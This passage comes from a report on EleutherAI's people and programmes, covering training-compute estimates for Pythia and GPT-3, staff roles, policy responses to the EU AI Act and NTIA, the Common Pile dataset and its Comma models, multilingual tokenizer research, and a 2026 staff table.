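C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

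Pythia-12B has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text, so the same rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³, close to the published 3.14 × 10²³. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 15 times as much computation as training Pythia-12B.

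To convert operations into training time, an engineer needs to know the hardware's actual speed. Anthony said that an Nvidia A100, a common training processor at the time, should manage at least 115 trillion operations a second, and that anything slower meant something was wrong with the software. At that speed, training Pythia-12B would take about 52,000 processor-hours, or about eight and a half days on 256 A100s. The Pythia team used up to 256 processors at once.

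That is a best case because hardware fails and processors wait for each other. Anthony advised people to use the fewest processors that would finish in a reasonable time. He said doubling the number to halve the wait can instead triple it, because everything breaks every day. He also said GPT-NeoX's way of dividing up a model could be more efficient than the simpler method used by MosaicML, a company with its own training software, but was more likely to fail and needed more tuning. This made EleutherAI's training unusually dependent on experienced people.

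The blog post was partly a remedy for that. Anthony said engineers at EleutherAI had been sharing these notes among themselves, and that most organisations kept such knowledge private. Anyone who reads the post can do the arithmetic above, but it is much harder to write down how to find one faulty processor among 256.

### Anthony's job at Zyphra

Anthony is now model training lead at Zyphra, a start-up that builds language models, according to his AMD author profile, *Quentin Anthony*. His August 2023 CV doesn't mention the company. He had the job when he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Training Zamba*, recorded just after Zyphra released its Zamba2-7B model. The episode is undated, but he mentions OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024. He therefore started after August 2023 and probably no later than autumn 2024.

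Zyphra wants models that run on people's phones and laptops and keep learning from their data. Standard language models are bad at this because they use attention, a mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones and needs more memory as a text gets longer. Zyphra mostly replaces it with Mamba, a design whose memory use stays fixed. Anthony said that Mamba alone did poorly at learning from examples in a prompt, so the Zamba models keep a little attention. The first version reused a single attention block after every six Mamba blocks.

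Anthony's new job uses the same skills as his work at EleutherAI but has a different goal. EleutherAI made Pythia a fairly conventional family of models because it wanted to learn about models in general, while Zamba is a commercial product with an unusual design. None of EleutherAI's main programmes has turned towards models for phones, so his move doesn't seem to have changed the direction of the institute's research.

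He did not leave EleutherAI either. He listed it as his affiliation on the 2025 *Deep Ignorance* study, and in December 2026 the staff page still names him as head of HPC. EleutherAI counts part-time workers as staff, so he can hold both roles, although neither employer has said how he divides his time. He also worked as a consultant for Stability AI and Mila while he was at EleutherAI in 2022 and 2023.

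Anthony appears to have said little in public about where EleutherAI should go. In the 2023 interview, he said he would finish his PhD and then "who knows where I'll go next". He thought the institute was different because it had no commercial secrets to protect and could share everything it learned.

### Purohit's post and training today

Purohit, the head of engineering in March 2023, co-wrote the Pythia paper. By August of that year Anthony was calling himself EleutherAI's "head engineer". His CV from the same month lists only his HPC title, so he may have been describing that job loosely, but he may also have taken over from Purohit. The current staff page lists neither Purohit nor a head of engineering, and it gives no end date for the post. HPC is the only part of engineering that still has a named head.

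EleutherAI still counts GPT-NeoX and Pythia among its current work. The natural language processing team is responsible for training software and offers HPC support to outside groups. At least three of Pythia's 13 authors, Biderman, Anthony and Mohammad Aflah Khan, are on the staff page, so some of the people who know how the models were made are still there. It is less clear how actively anyone is developing GPT-NeoX, since maintaining a training library can mean adding major features or just making sure it works on new hardware.

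The institute still trains models. By the rule from "Transformer Math 101", each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, slightly more than Pythia-12B. EleutherAI has also helped to train models on the Common Pile. Two years after Pythia, with Schoelkopf gone and Anthony working mainly elsewhere, it could still take part in training runs of the same size. It has not moved up to much larger runs, but it had stopped trying to do so before either of them changed jobs.

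## Who leads policy and open data, and who is on the staff in 2026?

Aviya Skowron is EleutherAI's head of policy and ethics and the only person on its policy team. According to EleutherAI, the team handles AI policy, data governance and licensing. Skowron has therefore worked on both regulation and the Common Pile, the institute's openly licensed training text.

### Skowron's policy work

Skowron was an author of the Pythia paper in April 2023, according to Hugging Face's *Aviya Skowron*, so they were contributing to EleutherAI around the time it became an institute. There seems to be no public statement of when they became head of policy, but they had the job by 2024, according to All Things Open's conference biography *Aviya Skowdron* (2024), which misspells their name. They were then advising developers and policymakers, had worked on EU and US regulation, and were a research affiliate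 at the Australian National University.

The institute's first big policy fight was over the EU AI Act. In July 2023 EleutherAI objected that the European Parliament's draft made no distinction between Google, a non-profit and a hobbyist. Its main example was Pythia, which by its count would have needed over 5,000 sets of documentation and tests because the draft treated every saved copy of a partly trained model as a separate model. (Pythia's eight sizes, two datasets and 154 copies of each model make about 2,500, so the count presumably includes other variants.) The draft also required energy data that EleutherAI couldn't always get, because it used other people's processors and some cloud companies kept the figures secret.

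EleutherAI joined Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and two other organisations in asking for lighter rules for open-source developers. It also promised to publish everything it spent on complying with the final law, which would help show what regulation costs a small research group.

In October 2023 Skowron and Biderman co-wrote a critique of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of how much AI developers disclose. Their critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges et al., 2023), argued that the index measured transparency too imprecisely.

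A few months later, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments on whether open-weight models were worth their risks, and its request named EleutherAI as one of the developers of large public models. EleutherAI replied that restrictions would do more harm than good, according to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. It argued that people close to where an open model is used can control it better, study its internal behaviour and check its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. A hospital could also run the model itself instead of sending patients' records to a company.

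The point about training data is an argument for open data. Many companies release a model's parameters but not the text they trained it on, so outsiders can't check that text. It is hard to tell whether EleutherAI's reply had any influence, since NTIA received 332 comments and many other organisations took a similar position.

### Open data with Mozilla

On 11 June 2024 EleutherAI and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to discuss how to build open training datasets. Skowron and Biderman were two of the four project leads for the resulting paper, which Mozilla published in January 2025.

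Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, distinguished three levels of openness. At the lowest, developers explain how they made a dataset in enough detail for others to make a very similar one. At the middle level, anyone can also download it. At the highest, every document in it is also openly licensed or in the public domain. EleutherAI's original Pile reached only the middle level, and sites that hosted it had removed it because of copyright complaints.

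Reaching the highest level is difficult. A Creative Commons licence on a web page may cover a single photograph and none of the text. The New York Public Library estimates that around 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the US public domain because their copyrights weren't renewed, but nobody has identified exactly which ones. Letting authors withdraw their work also makes a dataset harder to reproduce.

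Baack and colleagues also warned that loose groups of volunteers are poorly equipped to manage legal risk. They noted that a legal entity can limit individual contributors' liability. EleutherAI had no legal entity when it released the Pile in 2020, so incorporation probably made a project like the Common Pile easier to take on.

### The Common Pile

EleutherAI and about a dozen partners released the Common Pile v0.1 in June 2025 after two years of work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes the dataset as the largest collection of openly licensed text to date, with 8 terabytes from 30 sources. These include research papers, court decisions, patents, computer code and old books. The team also transcribed over 1.1 million YouTube videos.

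The team accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which ruled out the common "non-commercial" licences. A bigger problem was licence laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so. The team therefore left out several popular sources whose licence labels it didn't trust. For ordinary web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. It also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

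To test the text's quality, the team trained small 1.7-billion-parameter models on different datasets, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and beat the one trained on the original Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, a dataset of carefully filtered but unlicensed web pages, still did better on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on academic knowledge and badly on everyday common sense, probably because the dataset has many research papers and few personal blogs or hobby sites.

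The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat models with similar training budgets, including Meta's first Llama model of that size, on over half the tests, and was especially good at writing code. The second was competitive with Llama 2 and two other models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

EleutherAI's blog post announcing the release, *The Common Pile v0.1*, argues from these results that developers don't need unlicensed text to get good performance. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that openly licensed text is good enough at this scale. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. A developer couldn't easily train on that many tokens from the Common Pile, because even the 2-trillion-token run used some sources up to 16 times. EleutherAI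 expects the gap to narrow as more open text becomes available, and wants to work with libraries and archives to produce it.

Nine of the paper's 27 authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and four of those nine are on the current staff page: Biderman, Skowron, Baber Abbasi and Sebastian Majstorovic. The three joint first authors were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. One of them was Colin Raffel, whom EleutherAI had named as a director in 2023. The team trained Comma with Meta's Lingua software rather than EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. So although the 2-trillion-token run took nearly four times as much computation as Pythia-12B, it is weak evidence of how much training EleutherAI's staff could do alone.

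Sebastian Majstorovic seems to have been the institute's main specialist in open data and was one of the top contributors to the Mozilla paper. In March 2026, Majstorovic's Hugging Face profile listed the role of open data specialist at EleutherAI. By June, Hugging Face listed Majstorovic as chief executive and founder of the company Datovis and as an open data consultant for EleutherAI. The staff page still lists Majstorovic as a member of technical staff, so the change looks like a new working arrangement rather than a departure.

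### Arnett and languages other than English

The Common Pile is mostly in English, and the team filtered out other languages before training Comma. EleutherAI's recent multilingual work has come largely from Catherine Arnett, a linguist with a PhD from the University of California, San Diego. Arnett was previously lead research scientist at PleIAs, the start-up that made Common Corpus, one of the collections the Common Pile beat. The two organisations already knew each other's work from the Mozilla meeting, which had used both datasets as case studies.

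Arnett probably moved to EleutherAI in the first half of 2025, though neither she nor the institute appears to have given an exact date. Hugging Face's *Catherine Arnett* shows that she was still updating PleIAs models in December 2024, and Talks.cam (2025) lists her under EleutherAI for a June 2025 Cambridge seminar that was later cancelled.

Much of her research is about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens before a model reads it. The same passage can need many more tokens in one language than in another, which makes a model slower and more expensive for speakers of the first language. Arnett (2025) reported that one of the best predictors of this difference was how a language uses spaces. Most tokenizers split text at spaces first, so no token can cover more than one word. Tokenizers that skipped this step produced fewer tokens, and their token counts differed less between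 languages. Changing the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary helped only some languages.

Arnett also worked on *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday practical knowledge in 141 language varieties. Most multilingual tests translate English questions, which can test a model's Swahili, for example, but not its knowledge of life where people speak Swahili. Over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries therefore wrote new questions by hand, and over half of these refer to local food, customs or other cultural details. A second set translates the same, less culturally specific questions into 131 varieties so that researchers can compare languages directly. The best models did well on average but much worse in languages with little available text. On this second set, the accuracy gap between languages was as large as 68%.

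EleutherAI was doing multilingual work before Arnett joined. Its Polyglot project trained models in languages other than English and Chinese, and EleutherAI traced the project to the BigScience collaboration and a group of Korean volunteers. Polyglot mainly built models, whereas Arnett studies why models work better in some languages than others. EleutherAI now lists multilingual research as a separate programme, covering tokenizers, data and evaluation.

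### Thirteen names and 15 staff

In December 2026 EleutherAI's staff page named 13 people:

| Team | Staff |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Stella Biderman, executive director |
| Natural language processing | Baber Abbasi, Pawan Ammanamanchi, Quentin Anthony (head of HPC), Catherine Arnett, Mohammad Aflah Khan, Sebastian Majstorovic, Sam Taylor |
| Interpretability | Nora Belrose (head), David Johnston, Gonçalo Paulo |
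| Policy | Aviya Skowron, head of policy and ethics |
| Operations | Celia Ashbaugh, assistant to the executive director |

EleutherAI's own count of 15 staff is two higher, and the organization doesn't explain the difference. Two people may have preferred not to be listed, or one of the pages may be out of date.

Either number is lower than the "over twenty" of March 2023, but that figure probably included people employed by other organisations. The current figures cover only the institute's own staff, some of whom have other jobs. Anthony also works at Zyphra, and Majstorovic runs a company. On a social media profile under the name Aflah (2025), Khan listed a job as a research software engineer at MPI-SWS, a Max Planck institute for computer science in Germany, and described the EleutherAI role as open-source work.

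A fair comparison would need the number of paid employees in each year and the hours they worked. EleutherAI has published neither.

### From volunteer to staff

Several of the 13 contributed to EleutherAI's work long before they appeared on this list. Biderman and Anthony both co-wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, February 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, when the group was still made up of volunteers. They are the only two of the paper's 17 authors on the staff page now.

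Ammanamanchi's connection also goes back to 2022. EleutherAI's paper list, *Language Modeling*, identifies Ammanamanchi as one of the group's contributors to BLOOM, the BigScience model. The publication record *Pawan Sasanka Ammanamanchi* also includes the institute's main 2024 paper on evaluation.

Khan was an undergraduate in Delhi when the Pythia paper came out, and ML Anthology's *Khan, Mohammad Aflah* lists Khan as a co-author of the paper. Khan reports being featured in September 2023 in EleutherAI's "Community Spotlight", a series about contributors. Khan later worked with Biderman on a study of how models memorise their training text. The dates when Khan and Ammanamanchi joined the staff are not public, but both had contributed to major projects well before December 2026.

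This route makes sense for a small institute because EleutherAI can see how people work before it hires them, and they already know its software and habits. There are other routes, since Belrose had already published with FAR AI and Arnett came from a senior job at PleIAs. Most volunteers are unlikely to join the staff. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* counts more than 150 community researchers, over ten times the number of people on the staff page.

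EleutherAI's newer way of bringing people in is the Summer of Open AI Research, a five-week online programme for people with little research experience. Volunteers organised the first one in August 2025 with no budget. They expected about 100 applications and got more than 500. According to EleutherAI, they accepted 142 people, 99 were still active at the end, and the projects led to at least four workshop papers.

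The programme doesn't seem to have produced any EleutherAI hires so far. Nobody who wrote those four papers is on the staff page, and participants who reported later jobs and fellowships mentioned no post at the institute. One joined the research training programme MATS. EleutherAI wants to train people to become independent researchers. Hiring isn't the programme's stated purpose, and the institute could employ only a few of the 99.
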